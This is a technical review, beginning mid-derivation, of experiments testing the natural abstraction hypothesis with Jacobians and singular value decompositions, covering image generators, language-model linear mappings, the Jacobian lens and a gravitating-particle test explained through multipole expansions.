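$$\Big(\sum_n J_n^{\mathsf T} L_n'' J_n\Big)\,d\theta \;=\; -\sum_n J_n^{\mathsf T} L_n''\,\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial x_n}\,dx_n .$$

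The matrix on the left is the Hessian. This experiment does not relate two distant parts of a system, so it does not test abstractability. It is closer to a test of convergence.

Wentworth tried it on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A handful of images that the network had misclassified or barely classified correctly dominated all the effects. The phenomenon he had hypothesized "just wasn't super relevant."

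The formula suggests why. Each image enters both sides with the weight $L_n''$. For a two-way classifier with the usual loss, this weight is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the right answer. The weight is 0.25 for an image on the borderline and about 0.000001 for one that the network gets right with 99.9999% confidence. If the network is that confident about 60,000 images and unsure about ten more, the ten have about forty times the total weight of the 60,000, assuming that the $J_n$ are of similar size. The steep directions then mostly reflect those ten unusual digits rather than digits in general. The formula also requires the loss to be zero, which it would not be if the network misclassified any training images.

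A commenter thought that some mathematically natural reweighting of the images might fix the problem. Wentworth agreed that it might, but he had spent little time on it before moving to a different kind of network. Other commenters doubted the design itself. One expected the calculated change in the images to depend on accidents of a particular network, such as which of the always-white background pixels it used as a constant, and so to be meaningless for another network. Another argued that two networks with zero loss behave so similarly that their Hessians would probably match anyway, so a match would be uninformative.

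### An image generator and its local degrees of freedom

Wentworth's next network was a simple image generator, which turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image. Nearby latent vectors usually give similar images. He calculated the Jacobian of the image with respect to the latent vector and took its SVD. Each right singular vector is a direction for nudging the latent vector, the matching left singular vector is the resulting change in the pixels, and the singular value is the size of that change.

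A large singular value marks a local degree of freedom, a way the image can easily vary. For a handwritten 7, this might be a change of slant. Small changes in the latent vector cannot produce image changes in directions with singular values near zero, such as a single grey pixel appearing in a corner.

His first result came from two separately trained generators. He found a latent vector for each so that both produced approximately the same image, and then compared their Jacobians. Roughly the same directions in image space were local degrees of freedom for both. One strength of this comparison is that pixels mean the same thing for both networks. Networks generally use their latent variables differently, so the third number in one latent vector need not mean the same as the third in the other. A smooth, reversible change of latent coordinates also leaves the set of reachable image directions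 unchanged, although it can alter the singular values and their order.

This was the first result in the project to bear on convergence, since it compared what two trained systems had learned. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two random ten-dimensional subspaces of the space of 784-pixel images would overlap by only about 1%. But both generators had learned to imitate the same data, and if they do this well, both must allow roughly the variations that the data contain near a given image. They could therefore agree even if they had nothing in common internally. The commenter who had suggested reweighting made this point, and Wentworth had already said that the experiment revealed little about network internals. It would help to know how well the generators agreed when they produced two different images. If the overlap was almost as high, the original agreement might reflect only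 a shared preference for smooth changes.

The second result comes closer to the 2021 experiments, because it concerns distant parts of one system. Wentworth took a chunk of the image, calculated its Jacobian with respect to the latent vector, and used the SVD to find the latent directions to which that chunk was most sensitive. He then did the same for other chunks. A rough local version of the hypothesis makes two predictions about chunks that are not adjacent:

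- they should depend strongly on the same small number of latent directions;
- apart from those few, they should not be sensitive to the same directions, so that they are roughly independent once the few are known.

Wentworth said that this was "basically correct."

The link with cross-covariance is direct. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the Jacobians of chunks $A$ and $B$, and suppose that the latent vector varies by a small independent amount with variance $s^2$ in every direction. Then

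$$\mathrm{Cov}[A,B] \approx s^2 J_A J_B^{\mathsf T}.$$

If the columns of $V$ are the few shared latent directions, at right angles and of length 1, the covariance that remains once their values are known is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[A,B \mid V^{\mathsf T}z] \approx s^2 J_A\,(I - VV^{\mathsf T})\,J_B^{\mathsf T}.$$

The first prediction concerns the leading directions of $J_A$ and $J_B$, while the second requires this remainder to be small. Both are necessary. Take three latent variables and two chunks of two pixels each, with

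$$A = (3z_1 + z_2,\; 3z_1 - z_2), \qquad B = (3z_1 + z_3,\; 3z_1 - z_3).$$

Both chunks depend most strongly on $z_1$, and once $z_1$ is known they are independent. If $B$ used $z_2$ in place of $z_3$, both chunks would still depend most strongly on $z_1$, but they would remain correlated through $z_2$ once $z_1$ was known, so a one-number summary would be incomplete. In 2021 Wentworth had only inferred from the size of the singular values that the leftover information was negligible. Here he checked whether the chunks still shared any information.

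He called all of this "rough heuristic testing" and said he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory. The thread contains no spectra, code or controls, and it does not give the size of the latent vector or the number of shared directions. *The Plan 2022 Update* (1 December 2022), his annual research review, covers the work in one sentence. He wrote that he had tried to calculate "local" natural abstractions "in a generative image net, and that worked quite well." He and another researcher had also tried to find natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, but this "basically did not work." The Jacobian method was not available there because the cells are discrete.

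### What a short latent vector guarantees

Some of the image result would have held for any generator, trained or not. If the latent vector has 10 entries and the image has 784 pixels, the Jacobian is a 784-by-10 table with an exact rank of at most 10. To first order, small changes to the latent vector therefore cannot move the image in at least 774 independent directions. Two chunks of the image can share at most ten numbers, however far apart they are and whatever the image shows. The latent vector acts like the small group of messengers in the earlier example, except that the network's designer chose its size.

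The design guarantees independence in the same way. A generator of this kind varies only through its latent vector, so no two chunks can covary once all ten entries are known. The result is informative only if there are far fewer shared directions than latent variables. Finding three shared directions with 500 latent variables would be impressive, while finding seven with ten would be close to what the design forces.

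Chance overlap depends on the same ratio. If each chunk responded most strongly to $k$ random directions out of $d$, the two sets would overlap by $k/d$ on average. This is 30% for three directions out of ten, which could look like rough agreement, but only 0.6% for three out of 500. Running the chunk experiment on an untrained generator with the same architecture would have shown how much of the result came from learning.

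### Image generators on a larger scale

The year before, Wang and Ponce (2021) had studied the same kind of Jacobian more thoroughly in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, using generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network learns to make images that fool a second network, which learns to tell them from real ones. To find out how quickly an image changes in different directions through the latent space, Wang and Ponce calculated the matrix $H = J^{\mathsf T}J$, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of the Jacobian $J$. Here $J$ covers both the generator and a measure of how different two images look.

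For each generator, Wang and Ponce calculated $H$ at 100 to 1,000 random latent vectors. The eigenvalues ranged over five to ten orders of magnitude, and a few were much larger than the rest. To measure this concentration, they counted the directions needed to reach a given share of the eigenvalues' sum. The table shows some of their results, including two for a network that generates piano sounds.

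| Generator | Latent dimensions | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN (clothing) | 120 | 17 | 35 | 65 |
| BigGAN (many kinds of object) | 256 | 10 | 53 | 149 |
| PGGAN (faces) | 512 | 57 | 167 | 325 |
| StyleGAN2 (faces), input space Z | 512 | 7 | 17 | 41 |
| StyleGAN2 (faces), inner space W | 512 | 153 | 345 | 471 |
| WaveGAN (piano), comparing waveforms | 100 | 17 | 38 | 74 |
| WaveGAN (piano), comparing spectrograms | 100 | 2 | 9 | 19 |

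The length of BigGAN's latent vector limits its variation to 256 directions, but ten account for 99% of it. This makes Wentworth's first chunk finding less surprising. The leading directions included which way an animal's head points, its size and how close it appears. These change large areas of the image at once, so two distant chunks would both respond strongly to them. Wang and Ponce did not divide their images into chunks, so their results don't show whether the chunks are otherwise independent.

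The counts depend heavily on the cutoff. In BigGAN, reaching 99% takes ten directions, but reaching 99.99% takes 149, more than half of the total. By the 99% measure, each of the two pairs of neighbourhoods that Wentworth printed in 2021 would need only one variable, because squaring the singular values increases the largest one's share of the total.

They also depend on coordinates. StyleGAN2 transforms its input, a vector in a space called Z, into a vector in a space called W, and then makes the image from that. The face generator in the table needs 7 directions in Z and 153 in W, although the images are identical. The figure for Z is more relevant here because the entries of a vector in Z are independent and equally variable, which is the condition under which a Jacobian's singular values correspond to information. Vectors in W vary more in some directions than in others, and the Jacobian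 with respect to W does not account for this. The piano network's count also depends on how its outputs are compared, and a different way of comparing sounds reduces it from 17 to 2. But for three of the image generators, changing the measure of difference between images changed the results very little.

Wang and Ponce also ran a control that earlier experiments in this line had lacked. They shuffled the weights within each layer of a generator, which preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys what the network has learned. The shuffled generators had flatter spectra and smaller leading eigenvalues, so training makes the spectrum drop more steeply than multiplying random matrices does. In BigGAN, they traced this effect to later layers strongly amplifying the same latent directions that the first few layers amplified most. Shuffling removed this alignment.

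They offered two explanations for the alignment. One is that images of the real world vary mainly in a few ways and a good generator reproduces this, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest. The other is that training by gradient descent tends to align a network's layers whatever the data. Mathematicians had proved a similar result for deep linear classifiers, but nobody had extended it to image generators. One could distinguish these explanations by training a generator on images with many equally important kinds of variation and checking whether a few directions still dominated.

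A Jacobian describes a network only near one input, so Wang and Ponce compared the matrices from different latent vectors. In BigGAN, a direction's effect at one point predicted its effect at another with an average correlation of 0.93 on a logarithmic scale and 0.66 on a linear one. For the original StyleGAN's face generator, the correlations in Z were 0.64 and 0.38. The leading directions are fairly stable in some generators and less so in others. Where they are stable, one can average $H$ over many points and use the result everywhere. In a generator with 4,096 latent dimensions, Wang and Ponce restricted a search for particular images to 500 dimensions without getting worse results. That is a large reduction, but 500 is still far more than the handful of dimensions one would expect from the hypothesis for a chair.

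Two of their findings bear on the hypothesis's other claims. First, several face generators with different architectures had leading directions for the same changes, including head direction, age and gender. Wentworth had found similar agreement between two generators, and this result extends it across architectures, though again the networks were trained on similar data.

Secondly, they asked 185 people to look at images altered along particular directions. Only 48.5% saw any change along the ten weakest directions, compared with 93.5% for the ten strongest, which have the largest singular values. But 89.8% also saw a change along random directions that excluded the fifteen strongest, though the researchers used steps several times larger for these, so the variation that people can see is not confined to the top fifteen. People found changes along the strongest directions no easier to describe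 than changes along those random ones. The strongest directions did score slightly higher for having the same effect on different images (6.7 out of 9, against 6.4). Overall, the results give modest support for human-compatibility.

### Language models one prompt at a time

Language models turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers, rather than starting from a short latent vector. Dozens of layers then combine the embeddings to predict the next token. If distant parts of a language model share only a few numbers, that is not an obvious consequence of the design.

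One LessWrong user looked for the directions that a language model uses when it continues a particular prompt. The user ranked the directions by singular value, removed them starting with the smallest, and searched for the smallest number that left the model's original continuation at least as probable as before. That number was 1,886 for an answer about the meaning of life, 2,518 for a list of English words with their French translations, 2,696 for a message congratulating a team, and 3,329 for an explanation of relativity. The directions did not separate into a general set and a set for each task, which the user had hoped to find. The number of directions that any two prompts shared was within about 1% of what random selection would predict.

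These numbers are not comparable with Wentworth's three or seven, because they cover everything the model needs for an entire continuation, rather than what one part shares with a distant part, and because the user's criterion was strict. But the test improves on counting singular values by checking whether the discarded directions mattered. When the user removed directions one at a time, those with larger singular values usually affected the probabilities more, but there were clear exceptions. The criterion was also incomplete. With only the 1,886 directions that preserved the original answer about the meaning of life, the model wrote broken, repetitive sentences when asked for a new continuation of the prompt.

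Another forum user took the Jacobian of part of a network at one data point and looked for rotated coordinates in which most of its entries were close to zero. If the search succeeds, each output coordinate depends on only a few input coordinates, which makes the calculation easier to follow. This kind of sparsity is different from low rank, since a large identity matrix is sparse but has full rank.

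Wentworth suggested looking for a single rotation that made the Jacobian sparse at many data points at once. With free rotations at both ends, the SVD can diagonalize any single Jacobian, whether or not the network has learned anything, so only agreement across data points would reveal something about the network. He also suggested splitting part of the network into two consecutive stages and comparing the rotation found for the first stage's output with the one found for the second stage's input. The user doubted that they would match and described the method as the most obvious thing to try, with no principled basis. Wang and Ponce found alignment between the layers of BigGAN, which is some reason to expect at least a partial match in trained networks.

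In 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more systematic version called the local interaction basis. It drops directions that don't affect later calculations and lines up the rest with singular vectors of the Jacobians between adjacent layers, using many inputs. It gave sparser connections than PCA in small networks for arithmetic and image classification, but no substantial improvement in language models. Because it compares adjacent layers, it doesn't show how much distant layers share.

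### A linear map for each token

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) gives the most detailed figures for language models. Golden related each token's input embedding to the model's output prediction, so the two distant parts are the two ends of the network. The paper covers the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, plus one model from each of several other families. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covered models up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

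The method does not use the ordinary Jacobian. Golden noticed that each operation in these models has the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. For a given prompt, one can run the model once, freeze every $A(x)$ at the value it took, and differentiate as though those values were constants. The result is a "detached" Jacobian, with one matrix $J_i^{+}$ for each token's embedding $x_i$, and the matrices reproduce the model's predicted output embedding $y$:

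$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}x_i$$

For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. In double precision, the sum matches the model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, but the same sum with ordinary Jacobians is far from that output.

A simplified version of one operation shows what the freezing changes. Language models repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard length, roughly by calculating $x/\lVert x\rVert$. At $x = (3,4)$, the ordinary and detached Jacobians are

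$$J = \frac15\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{+} = \frac15\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $J^{+}$ by $x$ gives the correct output, $(0.6, 0.8)$. Multiplying $J$ by $x$ gives zero, because the output is rescaled and so doesn't change when $x$ gets longer. $J$ therefore has rank 1, while $J^{+}$ has rank 2. The detached Jacobian describes exactly how the output was built from the input, while the ordinary Jacobian describes how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Only the ordinary Jacobian has the link to covariance, and hence to shared information, that Wentworth's approach relies on.

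Golden summarised the spectra with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix equals 1 if the matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and $n$ if it has $n$ equal nonzero ones. In the version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Golden reported that the stable rank for the first token, averaged over 100 short phrases, was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Each rank comes from a single prompt, so these averages show that the rank is typically low at one input, but not that the same few directions matter for all 100 phrases.

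Even with a stable rank this low, more than one number can get through. With 3,072 singular values, a stable rank of 1.06 is compatible with a second value a quarter as large as the first and the rest zero, or with all 3,071 others each 0.4% as large as the first. The second pair of neighbourhoods in Wentworth's 2021 network has a stable rank of 1.006, and up to eight variables could matter there. The Llama figure has a further problem, because the model's first token is a marker that opens every text and so carries no information about the prompt. The later tokens are the relevant ones, and the first real word had a higher stable rank than the marker.

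The near-perfect reconstruction doesn't strengthen the case for low rank either, because for any input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $yx^{\mathsf T}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ has rank 1 and maps $x$ exactly to $y$. Golden's matrices are constructed differently, so their low stable rank is a real finding about the models, but it needs a baseline. Golden found that the stable rank of the combined transformation falls steadily as more layers are included. The stable rank of a product of random matrices also falls as more matrices are multiplied. Shuffling the weights, as Wang and Ponce did, would show how much of the fall in Golden's models comes from training.

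The singular vectors have recognisable content. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading vectors on the output side correspond to possible next words, such as "most" and "first". Those on the input side correspond to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some words that have no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, readable words appear only in the later layers. These results support human-compatibility more than the random Gaussian network could, though some of this is expected, since training pushes the output end to represent likely next words.

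Golden also took the matrix from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the same layer while the model processed unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden took this pilot result as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. Low rank would help to explain the result, because a matrix close to rank 1 gives nearly the same output direction for every input. Applying it to a new prompt therefore adds roughly the same "Golden Gate" vector.

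Golden stressed that each matrix is valid only at the exact prompt for which it was computed, and that it would be extremely different a short distance away. He considered this a minor limitation, since real inputs are always whole tokens and never points in between. But it is a serious limitation for measuring shared information, which depends on how the output varies with the input, because changing a whole token moves the input too far for the matrix to remain valid. A more direct test would replace one word early in a long text with many alternatives, record the prediction at the end of the text each time, and count the dimensions over which the predictions vary. This would also separate the two parts by a long stretch of text, whereas in an eight-token phrase the input and the prediction are many layers apart but all the words are close together.

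### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that also uses Jacobians but does not count ranks. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads a model's intermediate state by applying a Jacobian and then the final steps that normally turn the model's last state into words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes the associated J-space as the set of states one can build by combining a few vectors at a time, each made by passing a word's output direction through the Jacobian. The hope is that J-space approximates the space in which the model does its thinking.

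In an experiment described in Hugging Face's *J-Space*, researchers altered what Claude represented about a Spanish passage. Claude then answered "Victor Hugo" to a question that depended on identifying the language, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. The altered part of the state therefore seems to matter for reporting and reasoning about the language, while something else supports writing in it. Golden contrasted the lens with Jacobians that reproduce exactly how a network computes its output for one input.

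J-space is small in a different sense from the summaries that Wentworth looked for. A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, and its internal states have only a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors for all the tokens together could span the whole space. An SVD over many texts might then find nearly full rank even if the model used only ten of the vectors at any moment, because which ten it used would change with the text. A cross-covariance matrix or an average of Jacobians would miss this sparsity. A Jacobian at a single input could detect it, but wouldn't show which few directions would matter for the next text.

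## The 2023 test on two clusters of gravitating particles

Gravity between two separate clumps of matter is easier to analyse than a random network or a pair of colliding wheels. The force law is known exactly, it is smooth as long as the clumps stay apart, and physicists have long had ways to summarise a distant mass. On 18 August 2023, Wentworth posted a test on two such clumps on the forum Localcharts. The post has a few paragraphs, a plot from one run and a short Python script.

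The script scatters one cluster of particles at random in a unit cube and a second cluster in the same cube shifted by $(2,2,2)$. The nearest corners of the cubes are about 1.7 apart and their centres about 3.5 apart. If $x$ stands for all the positions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in the first cluster, the gravitational potential at a point $y_j$ in the second is

$$\phi(y_j, x) = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|y_j - x_i|}.$$

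Wentworth asked whether one could reduce $x$ to $k$ numbers $h(x)$, with $k$ much smaller than $3n$, and then calculate the potential at every $y_j$ from those numbers alone.

He expected the answer to depend on distance. If the clusters were very far apart, the first would act like a single point mass, and the three coordinates of its centre of mass would be enough to summarise it. If they were slightly closer, he expected the summary to also need a dipole. If they overlapped, there might be no short summary, because individual particles would affect their neighbours. It was unclear what would happen between these extremes, so he tested one intermediate distance.

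With a smooth summary of $k$ numbers, the Jacobian's rank would be at most $k$, by the chain rule. The post's text gives each cluster about 1,000 points, but its code uses 500 in the first and 450 in the second. The code's Jacobian is therefore a 450-by-1,500 matrix, whose rank could be as high as 450 without a short summary.

The three entries for particle $i$ in row $j$ are

$$\frac{\partial \phi(y_j,x)}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{y_j - x_i}{|y_j-x_i|^3}.$$

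They depend only on that particle's position. A single run with 500 random particles therefore tests 500 positions in the cube and is more informative than one Jacobian of a system whose parts interact.

The script plots the natural logarithm of the first 200 singular values, which Wentworth found fell in steps, like a staircase. A handful of components gave a relative precision of about $e^{-2}$, or 14%, which was roughly the size of the first drop. Further components added little precision until there were enough to reach the next drop. After about 120 components, only numerical error remained. Owen Lynch replied the same day that the staircase was "super interesting" but he needed to think more about it.

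### Steps of three, five and seven

Wentworth did not explain the staircase, but the standard way of describing a distant cluster accounts for most of it. Measure positions from the centre of the first cube. Let $\rho$ be the distance to a source particle, $r$ the distance to a target point and $\gamma$ the angle between them. Then, for $r > \rho$,

$$\frac{1}{|y-x|} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \frac{\rho^l}{r^{l+1}}\,P_l(\cos\gamma),$$

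where $P_l$ is a fixed polynomial of degree $l$, called a Legendre polynomial. Beatson and Greengard, in *A short course on fast multipole methods*, point out that this formula cannot yet summarise many sources, because $\gamma$ depends on both the source and the target. Spherical harmonics, a standard set of patterns on a sphere, solve the problem by splitting each order $l$ into $2l+1$ products:

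$$\frac{1}{|y-x|} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}\;\sum_{m=-l}^{l} R_{lm}(x)\,S_{lm}(y)$$

Each product has one factor for the source and one for the target. Summing the source factors over all the particles gives the multipole moments, $M_{lm} = \sum_i R_{lm}(x_i)$, which are a summary $h(x)$ of the kind Wentworth was looking for.

The order-0 moment is the total mass, which stays the same when particles move, so it drops out of the Jacobian. Order 1 has three moments, which are the total mass times the coordinates of the centre of mass. Order 2 has five, called the quadrupole, which describe how the cluster is stretched or flattened and in which directions. Up to order $p$ the total is

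$$\sum_{l=1}^{p}(2l+1) = p(p+2),$$

so the steps should end after 3, 8, 15, 24, 35, 48, 63, 80, 99 and 120 singular values. The tenth step ends at the place where Wentworth reported that the precision bottomed out.

This also means that the next refinement after the centre of mass is the quadrupole, which brings the total to eight numbers, and not the dipole, as he expected. The dipole of a cluster of equal masses is the same three numbers as its centre of mass.

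### How deep the steps are

Counting moments gives only the width of each step. The depth depends partly on the size of the target cube. A high-order moment has a weak effect at a distance, and this effect varies so smoothly across the target cube that its pattern there is nearly the same as that of some combination of lower-order moments. Only the difference between the two patterns adds a new singular value, so each step falls much further than the weakening of the moments alone would suggest.

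In a rough calculation for these two cubes, the second and third singular values are about 0.08 times the first, and the fifth to eighth are about 0.002 times the first. Each further order is then roughly 30 times smaller than the one before. Order 10 is around $10^{-14}$ of the largest value and order 11 is a few times $10^{-16}$, which is the limit of double-precision arithmetic. The staircase should therefore disappear into rounding error soon after the 120th value, as it did.

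The figure of 120 thus depends partly on the computer's numerical precision. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, the same script's singular values should fall to the level of rounding error after about 24 to 35 components. How the count changes with precision is more useful than the figure itself. By these estimates, about four singular values exceed 1% of the largest and about eight exceed 0.1%.

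The first steps of the staircase fit the simple count less well. Moving the whole first cluster towards the second changes the potential by nearly the same amount at every target point. Moving it sideways has a much smaller effect, raising the potential on one side of the target cube and lowering it on the other. The largest singular value should therefore be about 12 times the second, and the next two should correspond to sideways movements. The same calculation puts the 4th, 9th and 16th values partway down the drops between steps. A first drop of about $e^{-2}$ could be the one after the first value or the one after the third, and it is unclear from Wentworth's phrase "a handful" which he meant. The steps should also blur at higher orders, because components of the same order are not equally strong.

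### Would any smooth force give a staircase?

*Spectral properties of kernel matrices in the flat limit* (Barthelmé and Usevich, 2019) describes a similar staircase in matrices whose entries are a function $K$ of pairs of points, when all the points lie close together relative to the distance over which $K$ changes. If $\varepsilon$ measures the spacing of the points and $K$ is very smooth, like the Gaussian, the eigenvalues fall into groups that scale as $\varepsilon^0$, $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon^4$ and so on. The group that scales as $\varepsilon^{2k}$ has as many eigenvalues as there are monomials (products of coordinates such as $xy$ or $z^2$) of degree $k$.

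In three dimensions those groups contain 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 eigenvalues, while the gravitational orders contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 terms. Gravity has fewer terms because its potential satisfies Laplace's equation in empty space, so some combinations of monomials contribute nothing. At degree 2, for example, $x^2+y^2+z^2$ has no effect outside the cluster, which leaves five of the six independent combinations. Up to order 10, a general smooth force would need 285 numbers, compared with 120 for gravity.

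Smoothness is essential. For the exponential function $e^{-\varepsilon|x-y|}$, which has a kink where the two points meet, Barthelmé and Usevich found that only the first eigenvalue stands out and the rest shrink at the same rate. The short summary in Wentworth's test depends on the gap between the cubes, because the gravitational potential is smooth between separate clusters but becomes infinite where two particles meet.

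### The fast multipole method

Wentworth noted that the answer was already partly known because astronomers and physicists use such summaries to speed up simulations. Calculating the pull of every particle on every other takes about $N^2$ operations for $N$ particles, or a trillion for a million particles. *On the Efficient Implementation of the Fast Multipole Algorithm* (Greengard and Rokhlin, 1988) explains that the fast multipole method reduces this to a number proportional to $N$.

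The method divides space into boxes, each box into eight smaller ones, and so on. It calculates the moments of the smallest boxes and combines these to get the moments of the larger boxes. For boxes that do not touch, it uses the moments in place of the particles. Only particles in neighbouring small boxes interact one by one. Beatson and Greengard describe the saving as compression, because a fixed-length list of moments replaces a list of particles of any length.

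As far as Wentworth knew, nobody had shown that the method uses the smallest possible summary for a given precision, and he suggested his SVD as a quick check. The comparison is easy to make with an error bound that Kandappan, Gujjula and Ambikasaran (2023), in *HODLR3D*, state for the expansion. If sources of total mass $Q$ lie within a distance $a$ of the centre, stopping at order $p$ gives an error of at most

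$$\frac{Q}{r-a}\left(\frac{a}{r}\right)^{p+1}$$

at distance $r$. For Wentworth's cubes, $a$ is about 0.87 and $r$ is at least 2.6, so each extra order reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of three. Guaranteeing fourteen digits takes orders 0 to 29, which have 900 moments between them. That is twice the number of target points and more than seven times the 120 components from the SVD.

Part of the gap arises because the bound allows for the worst case, with all the mass in the corners of the cube. The rest arises because the moments work for targets in every direction outside the sphere of radius $a$, while the SVD summary has to work only for one cube.

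Engineers who build fast multipole programs have found the same gap. In an example in *A SVD accelerated kernel-independent fast multipole method and its application to BEM* (2012), the table that carries one box's influence to another was 296 numbers wide. A first compression reduced it to 84, but separate SVDs for each pair of boxes gave numerical ranks between 9 and 18 for the pairs shown. In *Pipelining the Fast Multipole Method over a Runtime System* (2012), separate SVDs for the 316 possible relative positions of distant boxes gave shorter summaries than large SVDs covering all the positions together.

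This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because a concept such as "the position of the cluster" is useful to observers in many places. The shortest summary for one observer can omit information that another needs, so the longer shared list is the better count of what the hypothesis is about. Wentworth's test uses a single target cube, so it gives the shorter list. The difference shrinks with distance, since the centre of mass is eventually enough for every observer.

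### Intermediate distances and hierarchical matrices

Research on hierarchical matrices answers much of Wentworth's question about intermediate distances. A hierarchical matrix divides a large table of interactions into blocks and uses low-rank approximations for the blocks between distant groups of particles. According to Kandappan and colleagues, Hackbusch pioneered this view of the fast multipole method in the late 1990s.

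Kandappan and colleagues put $N$ particles in each of two equal cubes and counted the singular values larger than $10^{-14}$ times the largest. They did this for the $1/r$ potential and two other force laws, and proved bounds on how fast the rank grows for $1/r$.

| Position of the two cubes | Rough growth of the numerical rank |
|---|---|
| Not touching | None |
| Sharing a corner | $(\log N)^3$ |
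| Sharing an edge | $N^{1/3}$ |
| Sharing a face | $N^{2/3}$ |

Their proof assumes evenly spread particles. Singh and Ambikasaran (2025), in *Rank of Matrices Arising out of Singular Kernel Functions*, extended the analysis of touching cubes to randomly placed particles, like those in Wentworth's script. They found that the required rank grows as the same powers of $N$ when the cubes share an edge or a face, and in proportion to $\log N$ when they share a corner. For cubes separated by at least one cube's width, they cite a result that the required rank depends on the force law and the precision, but not on the number of particles.

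Wentworth's cubes fall into the first row of the table, so the mismatch between 1,000 points in his text and 500 in his code makes little difference to the result. A million particles in each cube would give a matrix with a million rows, but its staircase would reach its lowest level at about the same place.

The last row shows a possible problem with adjacent objects. The number of particles near a shared face grows as $N^{2/3}$, and each can individually affect its neighbours across the face. For two touching cubic centimetres of wood with $10^{22}$ atoms each, $N^{2/3}$ is about $5\times10^{14}$. This is only a growth rate, but it suggests that a smooth force isn't enough to allow a short summary between parts that touch. For a short summary to exist, noise or chaos would have to remove most of the detail.

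### A known law, but nothing moves

Wentworth had to choose the variance of the random weights in the 2021 network, and its count of summary variables came from a single cutoff on singular values with no clear physical scale. The 2023 test uses a real force law. Its inputs are all positions in one unit and its outputs are all potentials in another, so the relative sizes of the singular values are much easier to interpret. If each coordinate is equally uncertain and an instrument measures each potential with the same error, the staircase of singular values shows how many combinations of positions the instrument can detect.

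The theory also gives the summary a meaning, which the network's summaries lacked. The first three singular vectors should correspond to moving the whole cluster along three directions, which changes its centre of mass. People often use that concept, so this modestly supports human-compatibility. Order 2 describes the cluster's overall shape, but few people have words for the seven moments of order 3. The script calculated the singular vectors, but Wentworth reported only the singular values, so he did not check whether the vectors match the theory.

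The same moments work for every arrangement of particles in the cube, and the potential is always a linear function of them, so this system has a short summary at every starting state. This follows from the multipole expansion. For an unfamiliar system, an SVD showing a low rank at one starting state would not guarantee a short summary at others.

Anyone who knew the fast multipole method would have expected the singular values to fall quickly, so the test is stronger evidence about the experiment's method than about the hypothesis. It shows that a few lines of code can recover a known short summary without being given the physics behind it, which is encouraging for systems where nobody knows the summary.

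The test also has no noise, so the small singular values still carry information. With exact arithmetic and randomly placed points, the rank would almost certainly be the full 450, and perfect measurements of the potential would reveal 450 separate facts about the first cluster. The short summary exists only because real measurements and computers have limited precision.

The particles also don't move in this test. The Jacobian relates the positions of one cluster to the potential at another at the same instant, whereas useful abstractions usually also help to predict the future. The centre of mass does this well, since an isolated cluster's centre of mass moves in a straight line at constant speed however its particles move. The quadrupole doesn't, because its future value depends on the particles' velocities and the forces between them. Eight numbers may therefore be too few to predict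 a cluster's later effect, even if they describe its current effect to within 0.1%.

### Discreteness and chaos

Wentworth expected this kind of test to fail mainly when a system is discrete or chaotic. Neither problem arises here, because the positions are continuous and the clusters do not move. Simulating their motion would probably introduce chaos, because the motion of hundreds of bodies under their mutual gravity is chaotic.

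For chaotic systems, Wentworth suggested differentiating one probability distribution with respect to another. In a sealed box of gas, the ordinary Jacobian becomes enormous because a tiny change in one atom's starting position greatly changes the later state. But if the starting positions are slightly uncertain, the same change has almost no effect on the later distribution of positions and velocities. Adding energy to the gas permanently changes that distribution. A derivative between distributions would therefore be sensitive to energy but barely to one atom's starting position, though he warned that it is far harder to compute.

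He called this unfortunate, because he thought chaos was probably responsible for "rather a lot of the nice abstractability in the real world", and gave the high-level variables of an ideal gas as an example. The two clusters have a short summary because gravity varies smoothly across a gap, so the test doesn't cover short summaries that arise from chaos.

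## How the results were judged, 2021 to 2026

Readers wrote much more about the natural abstraction programme as a whole than about the singular values it measured. One early exception was a draft newsletter entry by the editor of an alignment research digest, in the comments on Wentworth's April 2021 plan. The editor estimated that two neighbourhoods of the random network share about 3 to 10 dimensions, "depending on exactly how you count", and took this as support for abstractability, but thought the experiment gave little evidence about human-compatibility because people have no good concepts for parts of a random network.

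Both judgements remain valid. With a noise variance of 1, the two printed pairs of neighbourhoods have limits of about three and eight shared variables, both within the editor's range.

The editor also thought that some weak versions of the hypothesis were obviously true. If someone asked the language model GPT-3 a new type of question, it would answer in real words rather than random characters, presumably because it had learned English words as natural abstractions. But people wrote the text that GPT-3 learned from, so its vocabulary is little evidence of whether a system that learned from raw physics would arrive at human concepts. The editor considered Wentworth's version of the hypothesis much stronger and looked forward to the results.

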